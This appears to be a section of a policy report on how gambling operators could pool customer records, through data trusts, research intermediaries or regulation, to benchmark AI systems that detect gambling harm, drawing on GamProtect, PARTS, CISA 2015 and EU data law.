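Regulators know that firms share less if they expect publicity. In 2026 someone asked the Gambling Commission how often people had managed to gamble despite being registered with GamProtect, the British health scheme. In its reply, titled *GamProtect*, the Commission would neither confirm nor deny that it held such reports, partly because disclosure might deter its sources from sharing material. Withholding this information may keep reports coming in, but it also stops the public from finding out how often the scheme fails.

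The United States has tried to remove companies' legal fears about sharing cybersecurity data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets them share information about threats with the government and one another. Sharing is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains. A company that follows the Act's rules has a defence against lawsuits over sharing. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an antitrust exemption and protection for legally privileged material. Governments may not use the shared information to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities.

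The shield covers only technical signs of an attack and the defences against it, so it would not cover betting accounts or crash reports. It also does not protect a company from claims over the security breach itself.

It is also fragile, because Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A later stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal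 include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 8 December, the House introduced a spending bill containing another short extension (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act. Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected. But a benchmark needs new records regularly, so contributors relying on a similar law would have to decide at every lapse whether to stop sharing.

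### Competition law

Competition law gives operators another reason to hesitate, because rivals can use shared information about prices or plans to avoid competing. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually weigh the harm of an information exchange against its benefits. Under a former policy, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would not normally challenge a third-party survey of health care providers if the data were more than three months old and each published figure drew on at least five providers, none of which supplied more than 25% of the data behind it. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023 and their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies to rely on court decisions and individual cases.

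One such case involves RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. A settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage train its models on landlords' non-public data only if the data were at least 12 months old. Handing the records to a third party is therefore not enough by itself, because the legal risk depends on what the third party lets competitors do with them.

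Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs such exchanges. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a credit register, the Court of Justice held that sharing borrowers' records does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the system does not reveal which lender supplied a record, and all lenders can take part on equal terms. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, by contrast, the Court held that exchanging planned loan terms could be illegal even without proof of any effect on the market. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that competitors can exchange information indirectly, through a third party, but considers properly aggregated data much less risky.

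A pooled test should be easier to defend than RealPage's software or the Portuguese exchange if the body running it keeps prices and bonus terms confidential and returns only test scores. It is harder to defend in markets with few firms, because rivals may guess which result belongs to which firm even when code names are used.

### Account data from seven British operators

Great Britain has tried both a one-off collection of gambling records and a permanent system for sharing warnings about customers. The Gambling Commission and the charity GambleAware arranged the first, and seven operators agreed to take part. *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2* (Forrest and McHale, 2022) describes the method. The researchers began with a half-day workshop, where they explained why they needed the data and operators discussed what they could supply. Each operator then listed every British account on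 which someone had gambled between July 2018 and June 2019. The researchers, not the operators, chose 20,000 accounts from each list. They drew 70% of these accounts from customers who had gambled on more than 50 days, and weighted the results to correct for this. The final sample of 139,152 accounts represented 10.23 million accounts.

This made it hard for an operator to leave awkward accounts out of the sample, but operators could still decline to take part. According to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware study*, the seven operators held 85% of Britain's online betting market but only 37.5% of online gaming, which includes casino games and slots.

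The researchers also had to work without some of the data:

- They did not receive postcodes. NatCen, the research institute running the study, instead gave operators a table for converting each postcode into a neighbourhood deprivation score.
- Gender was missing for 14.1% of the accounts, which represented 24.2% of the population after weighting.
- Some operators had not kept the odds on losing bets.
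- The file listed every bet, but gaming came only in 15-minute totals, because slots players can make dozens of spins a minute. An AI system that relies on the size or speed of individual spins could not run on it.

Most of these gaps reflect privacy or practicality rather than a refusal to share. For testing AI, the larger problem is that the labels for problem gambling cover a different period from the account records. NatCen's *Patterns of Play* later identified problem gamblers among the account holders, but for their gambling between September 2020 and September 2021, more than a year after the account records ended. The records also come from only seven operators, so with the intraclass correlation of 0.02 assumed earlier, they could never be worth more than 350 independent true cases.

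### From a single customer view to GamProtect

The second British attempt began with a dispute over whether data protection law stopped operators from sharing customers' records. Operators told a House of Lords inquiry that it did, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, replied in March 2020 that the law was not a barrier. The Gambling Commission had already challenged the industry to build a "single customer view", which would show an operator whether a customer was at risk across several companies.

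The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2021) examined an ambitious version in which operators would send data on customers' time, spending and style of play to a central algorithm, which would return a risk score to all of them. The ICO concluded that this could be lawful without a new statute, either as a task in the public interest or because the operators had a legitimate interest in preventing harm. On either basis, operators could choose not to share and customers would have a right to object. A new licence condition would make sharing a legal obligation, and the Commission said it might be prepared to consult on one.

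The industry then built a much smaller system. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023), six operators and their trade body considered sharing risk scores but never fully developed the idea. They gave priority to customers who had disclosed a gambling problem to an operator and had their accounts closed as a result. That operator would pass on the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number, but not the reason. During 2022 the operators cut the number of qualifying disclosures from seven to five, dropping financial difficulties and effects on work or family life.

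The trade body argued that these details were not health data. The ICO disagreed, because anyone receiving them would infer a mental health problem and act on it. It still thought the sharing was likely to be lawful, with extra safeguards. But it found that the operators' risk assessment lacked detail, they had not justified how long they would keep the data, and their privacy notice did not properly explain the sharing to customers. The ICO ended its involvement before any live test, partly because of these problems and partly to use its staff elsewhere. The operators later said they had dealt with the risks, but the ICO did not check this. So the operators were wrong that the law prohibited sharing, but complying with it took work.

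The resulting scheme, GamProtect, was live at the four largest operator groups by September 2024 and had identified 5,527 customers, 88% of whom had an account with at least one other participant. Tim Miller of the Gambling Commission gave these figures in a speech to operators that had not yet joined (Miller, 2024, in *GamProtect Launch Event*). He called the benefits a "carrot" and said the "stick" was that the government might make sharing compulsory if participation stayed low. Two more companies, Broadway Gaming and Betway, have since joined, according to Payment Expert, and by 20 March 2026 the scheme had 12,778 people on its register. IAGR's *Data sharing for gambling operators* records that the government promised in 2023 to consult on compulsory sharing, but the *Gambling Law Reform Tracker* from the law firm CMS still lists participation as voluntary.

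The threat seems to have influenced the largest operators more than the rest, and the ten-operator example suggests why. Unlike a fine on an operator that holds back, a new rule would affect every operator, so preventing it is a public good. If avoiding the rule is worth 10 to an operator, spending 2 on the scheme makes sense only if joining cuts the chance of the rule by more than 20 percentage points. One of the four largest groups might believe it could have that much effect, but a small bookmaker could not. The Commission had also weakened the threat in October 2021 by saying it had no plans at that stage to mandate a particular solution.

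Operators' reluctance is only one explanation for such a narrow scheme. Racing Post's *Privacy watchdog backs plans allowing financial data to be shared* reports that bettors feared more account restrictions, and that the government thought a wider database was unjustified because it would intrude on people who gamble without harm. Miller said the scheme started with a small number of people at the greatest risk because that made it easier to test the technology.

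GamProtect's register could be valuable for testing AI because it holds far more self-declared cases than the 246 needed to estimate sensitivity. The cases would be imperfect labels, since they leave out everyone who never told an operator about a problem. But the scheme has no record of how the people on the register gambled, and its legal basis is protecting them rather than testing software. An evaluator would need the matching account histories and a separate legal basis for using them. A regulator could compel operators to provide the histories, as the French gambling regulator already can.

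## How a data trust would hold and release the data

An operator that contributes records depends on promises about who will see them and why, which a contract can set out. A trust goes further by giving the records to trustees, whom a court can remove or order to give up their profits if they put their own interests first. Lawyers developed trusts for land and money, and betting records fit them less well.

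### How trust law works

In a trust, one person (the settlor) gives a right (the trust property) to another (the trustee), who must use it for the benefit of a third (the beneficiary). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) traces the English version to landowners who left their estates with caretakers while on crusade. When some returned to disputes over who owned the land, the Courts of Chancery sided with them. A trust needs a clear intention to create it, defined property and specified beneficiaries, although the settlor can describe the beneficiaries as a class instead of naming them.

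Trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than a duty to be honest. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries bought shares using information they had obtained while acting for the trust. The trust also made money, but the House of Lords made them hand over their profit, less an allowance for their work. By the same rule, a trustee of betting records who used them to advise a vendor would owe the trust the fee, even if no operator or customer had lost anything.

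A trustee's personal creditors cannot take the trust property, and beneficiaries can ask a court to block a trustee's decision or replace the trustee. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers this court supervision hard to reproduce with a contract or a company.

### Two meanings of "data trust"

The term "data trust" entered British policy in a 2017 report on the AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti. They meant a repeatable framework that organisations could use to share data fairly and safely, and said it was not a legal entity. *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), by Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, proposes legal trusts in which individuals pool the rights that data protection law gives them, and trustees with fiduciary duties exercise those rights on their behalf. People could choose between several trusts with different approaches to risk.

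The two meanings caused enough confusion that some practitioners gave up the broad one. In *Essential requirements for the governance and management of data trusts, data repositories*, Paprica, Crichlow and colleagues (2023) revised a set of minimum requirements after 23 organisations, nearly all North American, had tried them. They stopped using "data trust" for every kind of data-sharing body, mainly because other writers increasingly reserved the term for legal trusts. Members of a Canadian public advisory council also disliked the term and thought people might think it meant a financial service.

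The difference matters in gambling because a trust of the kind Delacroix and Lawrence describe would not need the operators' consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, customers can demand a copy of their records, which operators must normally provide within a month. Trustees could make those requests for thousands of volunteers, collect each person's records from every operator they use, and send out the harm questionnaire themselves. If each volunteer had three accounts, the sample of about 1,540 online casino and slots players calculated earlier would take about 4,600 requests.

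Volunteers may differ from other customers, however, and the trustees would have to know their names. Companies also resist disclosing data. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, backed drivers from Britain and Portugal who sued Uber in the Netherlands. In April 2023, almost three years after the litigation began, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose more about its automated decisions.

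### One dataset from deed to winding up

Operators could also set up a legal trust themselves. Suppose ten operators in several countries want to test systems that detect player risk on their combined records.

A data trust begins with a deed that names the trustees, the beneficiaries and the purpose. The purpose might be to measure how well AI systems detect gambling harm, and the deed might expressly forbid using the data for training. The deed also sets out who appoints new trustees. If the operators can replace a majority of them at will, the trustees won't stay independent after the first result that embarrasses the operators.

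Each operator then sends the trust a pseudonymised copy of its records and keeps the original. It signs a licence that lets the trustees use the copy for the stated purpose for, say, five years. From then on the trustees have their own duties under data protection law, because they decide how the records are used.

A vendor that wants its system tested applies to the trustees, stating which version it is and what it claims the system can do. The trustees check the request against the deed. They can take advice from statisticians but make the decision themselves, and a trustee with shares in a rival vendor has to step aside. If they approve, the vendor sends a sealed copy of its system for the trustees' staff to run on the hidden test set.

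The trustees also have to check each release of scores against everything they have already published, because two averages together can reveal one operator's result. Suppose all ten operators supplied the same number of true cases, and the trustees publish an average sensitivity of 80%. One operator then leaves, and a new test of the same system on the other nine gives 82%. If the trustees publish that figure too, anyone can work out that the system caught only 62% of true cases at the operator that left, since 10 × 80 − 9 × 82 = 62.

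When the licences expire, the trustees delete the records or ask the operators to renew. The deed also has to cover the trust ending early. Under an English rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who together own the whole benefit of a trust can end it and take the property. If the ten operators were the only beneficiaries, they could jointly end the trust before it published a damaging report.

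### Who the beneficiaries are

That is one reason not to make the operators the beneficiaries. The records describe the operators' customers, but the test is meant to protect people who gamble, many of whom have no account with any of the ten. The founders have three main choices.

| Beneficiaries | Who could take the trustees to court | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operators | Any contributing operator | A bad result may harm the people the trustees must serve |
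| Customers whose records the trust holds | Any of those customers | Some may want their records removed, which weakens the test for the rest |
| The public, through a charitable purpose | The Attorney General or the Charity Commission | Nobody with a direct stake can easily enforce the duty |

English courts generally refuse to enforce a trust set up for a purpose rather than for people, unless the purpose is charitable. Publishing research that improves health would probably count as charitable, but selling vendors private test reports to use in advertisements probably would not.

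Suppose a test shows that every system misses most of the true cases at one operator, because its records leave out failed deposits. Publishing this would help the operator's customers and might lead the regulator to intervene, but it could also deter others from contributing data. If operators and customers were both beneficiaries, the trustees would have to be fair to both, and either side could sue. The trustees could ask a court for directions, but that is slow and expensive.

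A charitable trust with separate contracts for the operators would handle the case better. The trustees would owe their loyalty to the trust's purpose rather than to the operators. The contracts would give the operators specific rights, such as 30 days to correct errors before publication, but no veto.

The trustees may also notice that a customer seems to be in serious trouble. If that customer is a beneficiary, the trustees' loyalty might be a reason to warn them, but the trustees have only a code for the customer and have promised not to reverse it. The founders can write the deed to let the trustees send the code back to the operator, which knows who the customer is and already has a duty to act.

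### Whether data can be trust property

English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database tried to keep the database as security for unpaid fees. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company because a creditor can hold only tangible things in this way. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 makes it easier for courts to recognise new kinds of digital property, such as crypto-tokens. The Law Commission, which drafted the Act, did not think it would extend to pure information, since someone who passes on a fact still has it.

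The law professor Ben McFarlane argued in *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019) that a trust needs a right, but the data itself does not have to be property. Trustees already hold rights such as copyrights and contractual claims. In the ten-operator trust, the trustees would hold the licences, any database rights that the operators assign to them, and the right to keep the records confidential.

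But a trust over a licence gives the trustees only the rights that the licence grants. If an operator can cancel it with a month's notice, the trustees can count on only a month's access, however strict their duties are. They would also struggle to act against someone who obtained a leaked copy, because that person never signed the licence. They could sue for breach of confidence, but not simply as owners of the data.

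Customers may also be unable to transfer their own data rights to a data trust. An early draft of the EU's Data Governance Act stated that individuals could not delegate these rights to a data cooperative, a body that its members own and run. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a possible way round such a rule. The customer would keep the right but declare that they hold it on trust for the data trustee, who would direct its use under the terms of the data trust. This may satisfy an English court, but it relies on trust law, which most EU countries don't have.

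### Countries without trusts

France, Germany and Spain have no general equivalent of the English trust. France created a similar device, the *fiducie*, in 2007, but it cannot be used to make gifts, and only lawyers and certain financial firms may act as the fiduciary.

A foundation is usually a better substitute. A Dutch *stichting*, for example, is a legal person with no members or shareholders. It can own the licences and run the test itself, and its board must follow the purpose in its articles. A court can dismiss board members at the request of a prosecutor or an interested party. The operators could instead rely on contracts alone and give customers the right to enforce certain clauses. That is quicker to set up but offers less protection if the company holding the records becomes insolvent.

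An English court can order a trustee who lives in England to obey the deed wherever the records are, but enforcement is harder when the trustee lives abroad. Under the Hague Trusts Convention of 1985, member countries recognise foreign trusts and treat the trust property as separate from the trustee's own, though they can still apply their own mandatory rules. Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland have joined. France signed but never ratified it, and Germany and Spain have not joined. The Hague Judgments Convention, in force between Britain and the EU since July 2025, can help a beneficiary enforce a ruling abroad if the deed names the court that will hear disputes. It does not cover privacy cases.

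The practical solution is to keep the trustees and the computers in one country whose law recognizes trusts, and have every operator accept the jurisdiction of its courts. Restrictions on sending personal data to that country would still apply.

### The EU's rules for neutral intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates organisations that connect people or companies holding data with those who want to use it. The Act calls them data intermediation services. They must notify a national authority before they start but don't need its approval, according to the Act's recitals, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. According to the Spanish government's *Data intermediation services providers*, a provider may also ask the authority to confirm that it complies and, once confirmed, can call itself "recognised" and use an EU logo.

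The main requirement for a data intermediation service is neutrality. The European Commission tells providers to run the service through a legally separate entity and not to base its price on whether a customer buys their other services. Providers may use the data they acquire only to improve the intermediation service.

A trust that runs the tests itself and releases only scores may fall outside these rules. The Act applies to services that aim to set up commercial relationships between data holders and data users, and excludes closed groups. The Act would be more likely to cover a trust that gave approved vendors access to records from a changing group of operators.

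Only 27 organisations have registered, according to *Data Intermediation Services* by the analytics company SealMetrics, whereas the EU had expected 100 to 150. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed to repeal the Act and move a lighter version of its rules into another law. The table compares the current rules with the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft that EU governments considered in June 2026.

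| | Rules in force in December 2026 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Compulsory notification | Voluntary, for providers that want the label |
| Separation from other services | A separate legal entity | Functional separation, which can exist within one company |
| Public registers | National and EU | EU only |
| Pools whose members alone decide who may join | Excluded if the group is closed, a term the draft calls ambiguous | Not eligible for the label |

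An earlier draft would also have required fair and non-discriminatory access, including on price, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can't start until the Parliament has its own position, as Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. By early December the Parliament had paused its internal talks because of divisions in its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The 2023 rules therefore still apply.

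### Whether neutrality leaves anyone willing to run it

The case for loosening the rules is financial. The Council of the EU draft cites an official evaluation that found the current regime too strict for providers to find a sustainable business model. Suppose a pooled test set costs €1 million a year to collect, clean and protect, and 20 vendors each pay €20,000 for a test. The body running it would earn €400,000 and be €600,000 short. It could make up the difference by selling a detection system, but the neutrality requirement is meant to keep that business separate. The companies with the most expertise and money have little reason to run a service that cannot help them sell anything else.

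European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that the duties give the label its value. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* describes compulsory registration as a way to back the label with obligations that authorities can enforce. In a separate position paper, EDRi (2026) argues that the package as a whole shifts control towards the companies that hold data.

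The number of registrations may be low because strict rules kept providers away, because there was little demand for the service, or both. SealMetrics puts the expected savings from the voluntary regime and the end of legal separation at about €6 million a year, which could help existing providers without attracting many new ones.

The case for strict neutrality is stronger for a body that tests AI than for an ordinary data marketplace. A marketplace that also sells analytics may overcharge, but its customers can see the price, whereas outsiders cannot check whether a tester that also sells a detection system is favouring it, for instance through its choice of labels or of accounts for the hidden test set. Functional separation would still leave both businesses with the same owner.

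Outside funding would avoid that conflict. The June draft would let governments fund intermediaries that are legally separate from government. British gambling operators have paid a compulsory levy since April 2025, and a fifth of it goes to research. A trust deed can also authorise pay for trustees, but they can't profit from the role in ways the deed doesn't allow.

### What has been tried

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, explored three possible data trusts with the government's Office for AI in 2018 and 2019. One concerned parking and heating data in the London borough of Greenwich, and another concerned food waste. The third, which was closest to a shared resource for AI, was a proposal to pool images and sounds from conservationists in many countries, partly to train software that could help border officers recognise illegally traded animals.

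The Open Data Institute (ODI) pilots were design studies, and none set up a working trust. The ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data, a definition that also allows structures based on companies or contracts. The lawyers who advised on the pilots concluded that trust law was poorly suited to them. In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme led from Cambridge, funded three more pilots closer to the Delacroix and Lawrence model, covering a Scottish birth cohort, the town of Brixham, and family doctors' records.

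The best-known failure was in Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a waterfront district full of sensors. In October 2018 it proposed an independent "civic data trust" to control the data. Within days its privacy adviser, Ann Cavoukian, resigned. She wanted everyone who collected data there to remove identifying details at the source, but had learned that the company could not promise that third parties would do so.

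Sidewalk Labs' full plan, published in June 2019, renamed the body the Urban Data Trust. It would have reviewed proposals to collect or use data in the district, but it was not a trust in the legal sense. Critics objected that a private company was designing the oversight of its own project. In October 2019 the company and Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the site, agreed to drop the trust and rely on existing laws and public bodies. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty, and the trust was never tested. Hall concluded in the Ada Lovelace Institute report that calling something a trust does not make it trustworthy.

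No data trust, in the legal sense, appears to have supported an evaluation of an AI system on records from more than one country. The law doesn't rule out such a trust, but whoever set up the first would have to settle questions about licences, beneficiaries and foreign courts that nobody has yet tested together. In 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute described data trusts as a possible model that still needed piloting. It advised organisations that already hold data and want to share it, as betting operators do, to consider contracts or a company with an independent steward.

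## How research institutes pool competitors' data

Carmakers in the United States have pooled confidential records since 2018, under contracts instead of a trust. Their Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) measures how well driver-assistance features prevent crashes. MITRE, a private non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, holds the records and analyses them. PARTS resembles the pool a gambling benchmark would need, because its contributors compete with one another and one partner, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates the rest.

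### Who decides and who sees what

*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues) says the partners use a third party, MITRE, because of the "competitive and regulatory dynamics" among them. A binding charter and data agreements limit what MITRE may do with the records.

A governance board chooses the studies and acts only when every member agrees. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains that NHTSA and the carmakers have one vote each, although NHTSA's parent department pays all the costs. Carmakers contribute data and staff time, and can leave whenever they like. The partners borrowed the model from ASIAS, an aviation safety programme that MITRE also operates.

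For each car, the maker gives MITRE the vehicle identification number, the driver-assistance features installed at the factory, the dates of manufacture and sale, and whether the buyer was a fleet. Police crash reports also contain the identification number, so MITRE can link them to the makers' records. Before using the records, MITRE has to make them consistent. Carmakers use different names for the same feature, and police in one state may write "right rear bumper" while police in another give the point of impact as a position on a clock face.

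All the partners receive aggregate results, according to MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety*. Each carmaker also gets a benchmark of its own vehicles that no other partner can see. NHTSA gets only the aggregates. Public reports never attribute a result to a carmaker or vehicle model.

PARTS protects that anonymity by publishing a result only if it draws on data from at least three carmakers. If a total covered only two, each could subtract its own figures to find the other's, whereas with three, subtraction leaves only the combined figures of two rivals. One carmaker's departure can therefore prevent PARTS from reporting on a whole category of vehicle. In the study by Aukema and colleagues, the only minivans were the Honda Odyssey, the Chrysler Pacifica and the Toyota Sienna, so PARTS could not have reported on minivans without all three companies.

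The private benchmark gives carmakers a reason to join. An outsider can read the published averages for free, but only a contributor learns how its own cars compare with them. The ten-operator example has a similar rule, which lets only contributors use the test.

### Estimating crash reductions without mileage

The main PARTS studies had no mileage figures, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure to allow for differences in how much cars were driven. The method counts a type of crash that the safety feature being studied should not affect. For example, automatic emergency braking should stop an equipped car from hitting the one in front, but it should make little difference to how often other drivers hit the equipped car from behind. The number of times a group of cars is hit from behind can therefore be used as a proxy for how much the group is on the road.

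Suppose police reports contain these crashes:

| Cars | Hit the car in front | Were hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 300 | 600 | 0.5 |
| Without it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The first column alone suggests that automatic braking prevents 70% of crashes. But the cars with automatic braking were also hit from behind 40% less often, which suggests that they spent less time on the road. Comparing the ratios corrects for this:

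$$\text{reduction}=1-\frac{300/600}{1{,}000/1{,}000}=50\%$$

The researchers then use logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes with two possible values, to adjust for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

The method exaggerates the benefit if automatic braking causes some of the crashes in which the car is hit from behind, for example by stopping the car more suddenly than the following driver expects. If it caused 60 of the 600 such crashes in the table, the true reduction would be about 44%. PARTS has checked its result with a study that used mileage and other data from individual vehicles. According to NHTSA, that study estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% from the usual method. This agreement is good evidence that the method works for automatic braking. The method is less reliable for crashes in which a car leaves the road, because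 these happen more often on fast rural roads than rear-end crashes do.

Automatic braking has also become so common that few new cars lack it, whereas about half of the crash-involved cars from model year 2019 did. For later years, the researchers had to assume that cars without the feature would have kept getting safer at the pace measured from 2015 to 2019.

### What the larger pool found

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, which PARTS published in November 2025, used data on 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers that together accounted for more than 80% of US sales. Sixteen states supplied police reports on 21.2 million crashes. MITRE linked the two datasets, which produced records of 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes, 2.1 million of them relevant to the features under study.

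The table shows some of the results. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably consistent with the data.

| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Severity | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
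| Pedestrian automatic braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist | Any reported injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Lane-departure warning with lane-keeping assistance | Leaving the road | All | 5.3% | 3.1% to 7.4% |

The pedestrian result is the best evidence for the value of a larger pool. Aukema and colleagues had data on 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers and could not detect any effect. PARTS, with about twice as many vehicles, did detect one, although its estimate is still based on only 17,220 relevant crashes. The larger pool also included newer cars, whose systems may work better, so size may not be the whole explanation.

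Even this pool was too small to show whether pedestrian braking had improved. It did show an improvement in automatic braking, which reduced crashes by 45.5% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021–2023. The researchers also divided the pedestrian data into two periods instead of three, partly to keep carmakers anonymous.

The biggest gap in the PARTS data is that they record which features a car had when it left the factory, but not whether those features were on when it crashed. If a feature prevents 10% of crashes when it is on, and half of drivers switch it off, the study will find a reduction of about 5%. The weak lane-keeping result could mean that the technology does little or that many drivers don't use it. Earlier research cited in the study found that drivers use lane-keeping systems less than the other features. The study also combined different designs,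 such as braking systems that use only a camera and those that also use radar.

In January 2025, MITRE said future studies would try to determine whether features were switched on (*Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025). PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), published in August, still lacked this information. It looked for conditions in which the features might work less well. If cars with automatic braking make up a larger share of rear-end crashes on snow than on roads in general, for example, the system may work less well on snow. The study found such patterns for wintry surfaces, curved roads and older drivers, and for pedestrian braking when the person hit was aged 15 to 19. These patterns are leads for engineers to investigate, because the study did not directly measure how well the systems worked in each condition.

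### What anonymity costs

The 49.1% figure is an average, and PARTS does not publish how much carmakers differ. Three equally large companies whose systems cut crashes by 60%, 50% and 37% would average 49%. A car buyer would want to know each company's figure, but only MITRE would have all three.

Buyers can instead look at NHTSA's tests of individual models. In May 2026 the Tesla Model Y became the first car to meet a new pass/fail standard covering pedestrian braking, lane keeping and two blind-spot features (CollisionWeek, *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA's New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests*, 2026). However, these tests cannot measure how often a model's system prevents crashes over years of ordinary driving.

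NHTSA supplied crash data from 15 of the 16 states but, like the public, it cannot use the pool to find out whose braking system performs worst on snow. PARTS can estimate reductions in crashes, but it names no companies, so NHTSA has to rely on its legal powers outside the partnership for that information. Its compulsory crash reports do name companies, but they contain no mileage.

Carmakers may take part because their results are anonymous. Aukema and colleagues had data from companies with just over 65% of US sales. PARTS now covers about 90%, and 13 carmakers have contributed at some point, including Tesla and Volkswagen. But nobody has tried a version that names each carmaker's results, and carmakers might have joined anyway, since membership is free and includes a private benchmark. University of Michigan researchers have published results for General Motors' cars alone, which suggests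 that a carmaker may accept being named when its rivals' results are not published alongside its own.

The board's voting rule would make it hard to end anonymity even if most carmakers were willing, because a ranking would need the consent of every member, including the company that expected to come last. A new institute that wants to publish named results should therefore provide for them in its founding agreement, before anyone knows who will do badly.

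A gambling institute could probably reveal more than PARTS does. In PARTS, carmakers both supply the data and make the systems, so naming a system identifies the contributor. If a betting operator supplies records to test a vendor's software, the institute can name the vendor and keep the operator anonymous. Operators that build their own systems would still have to choose, as carmakers do, between staying anonymous and having their systems named.

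### Why donated gambling records went out of date

Universities have usually obtained gambling records as gifts. The best-known collection is the bwin dataset, which researchers released through the Transparency Project, an archive run by addiction specialists at Cambridge Health Alliance, a Harvard-affiliated hospital system. Ghaharian and colleagues recount that studies from 2012 and 2013 used the dataset to group customers by patterns of play. Another 2013 study used it as a benchmark to compare several kinds of predictive model. But the records are now at least 14 years old, and Ghaharian and colleagues warn that success on historical data may be a poor guide to how a system performs today.

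In 2023, to make its data easier to reuse, the Payments Research Collaborative at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, published a peer-reviewed description of transactions by online casino players and sports bettors and put parts of the data in a public repository. However, deposits and withdrawals do not show individual bets, and the university's later comparison of two brands had no labels for harm, so an evaluator could not use such records to measure a detection system's sensitivity.

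Researchers can sometimes get data without going through gambling operators. In 2024 David Zendle and Philip Newall released synthetic data modelled on the bank transactions of 424 people in the UK, linked to their scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index. The scores supply the missing labels, but only for a small group. Bank records also show only payments to a gambling company, not the betting that followed.

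A company that donates data once has little reason to keep it up to date, because it may earn some goodwill the first time but has to pay staff to prepare every update. A carmaker in PARTS gets a new private comparison with its rivals when it contributes to a new study, and a gambling institute could offer operators similar reports. But Ghaharian and colleagues expect government mandates to be the most successful way to obtain regular updates.

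### Pooling virus data from many countries

PARTS uses only American records, so it does not show whether a private institute can pool data from many countries. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, has pooled data internationally since 2008. It is a public-private partnership administered by a registered non-profit association, and it cannot require laboratories to contribute.

Scientists already had open databases such as GenBank, which let anyone use genetic sequences without restriction. But *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* points out that this approach works only if the people producing the sequences are comfortable uploading them. Many were uncomfortable doing so during the bird-flu outbreaks of the 2000s. Scientists worried that others would publish first, and Indonesia objected that foreign companies could use its viruses to make vaccines it could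 not afford.

A letter signed by more than 70 people, calling for a new way to share the data, led to GISAID, according to Shu and McCauley (2017). GISAID's main innovation was an access agreement, which *Data, disease and diplomacy* describes. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make their best efforts to collaborate with them. They may not pass the data to anyone outside GISAID or restrict how others use it. Contributors keep their rights in the sequences. Indonesia was one of the first countries to share data on these terms, according to the reference site EncycloReader.

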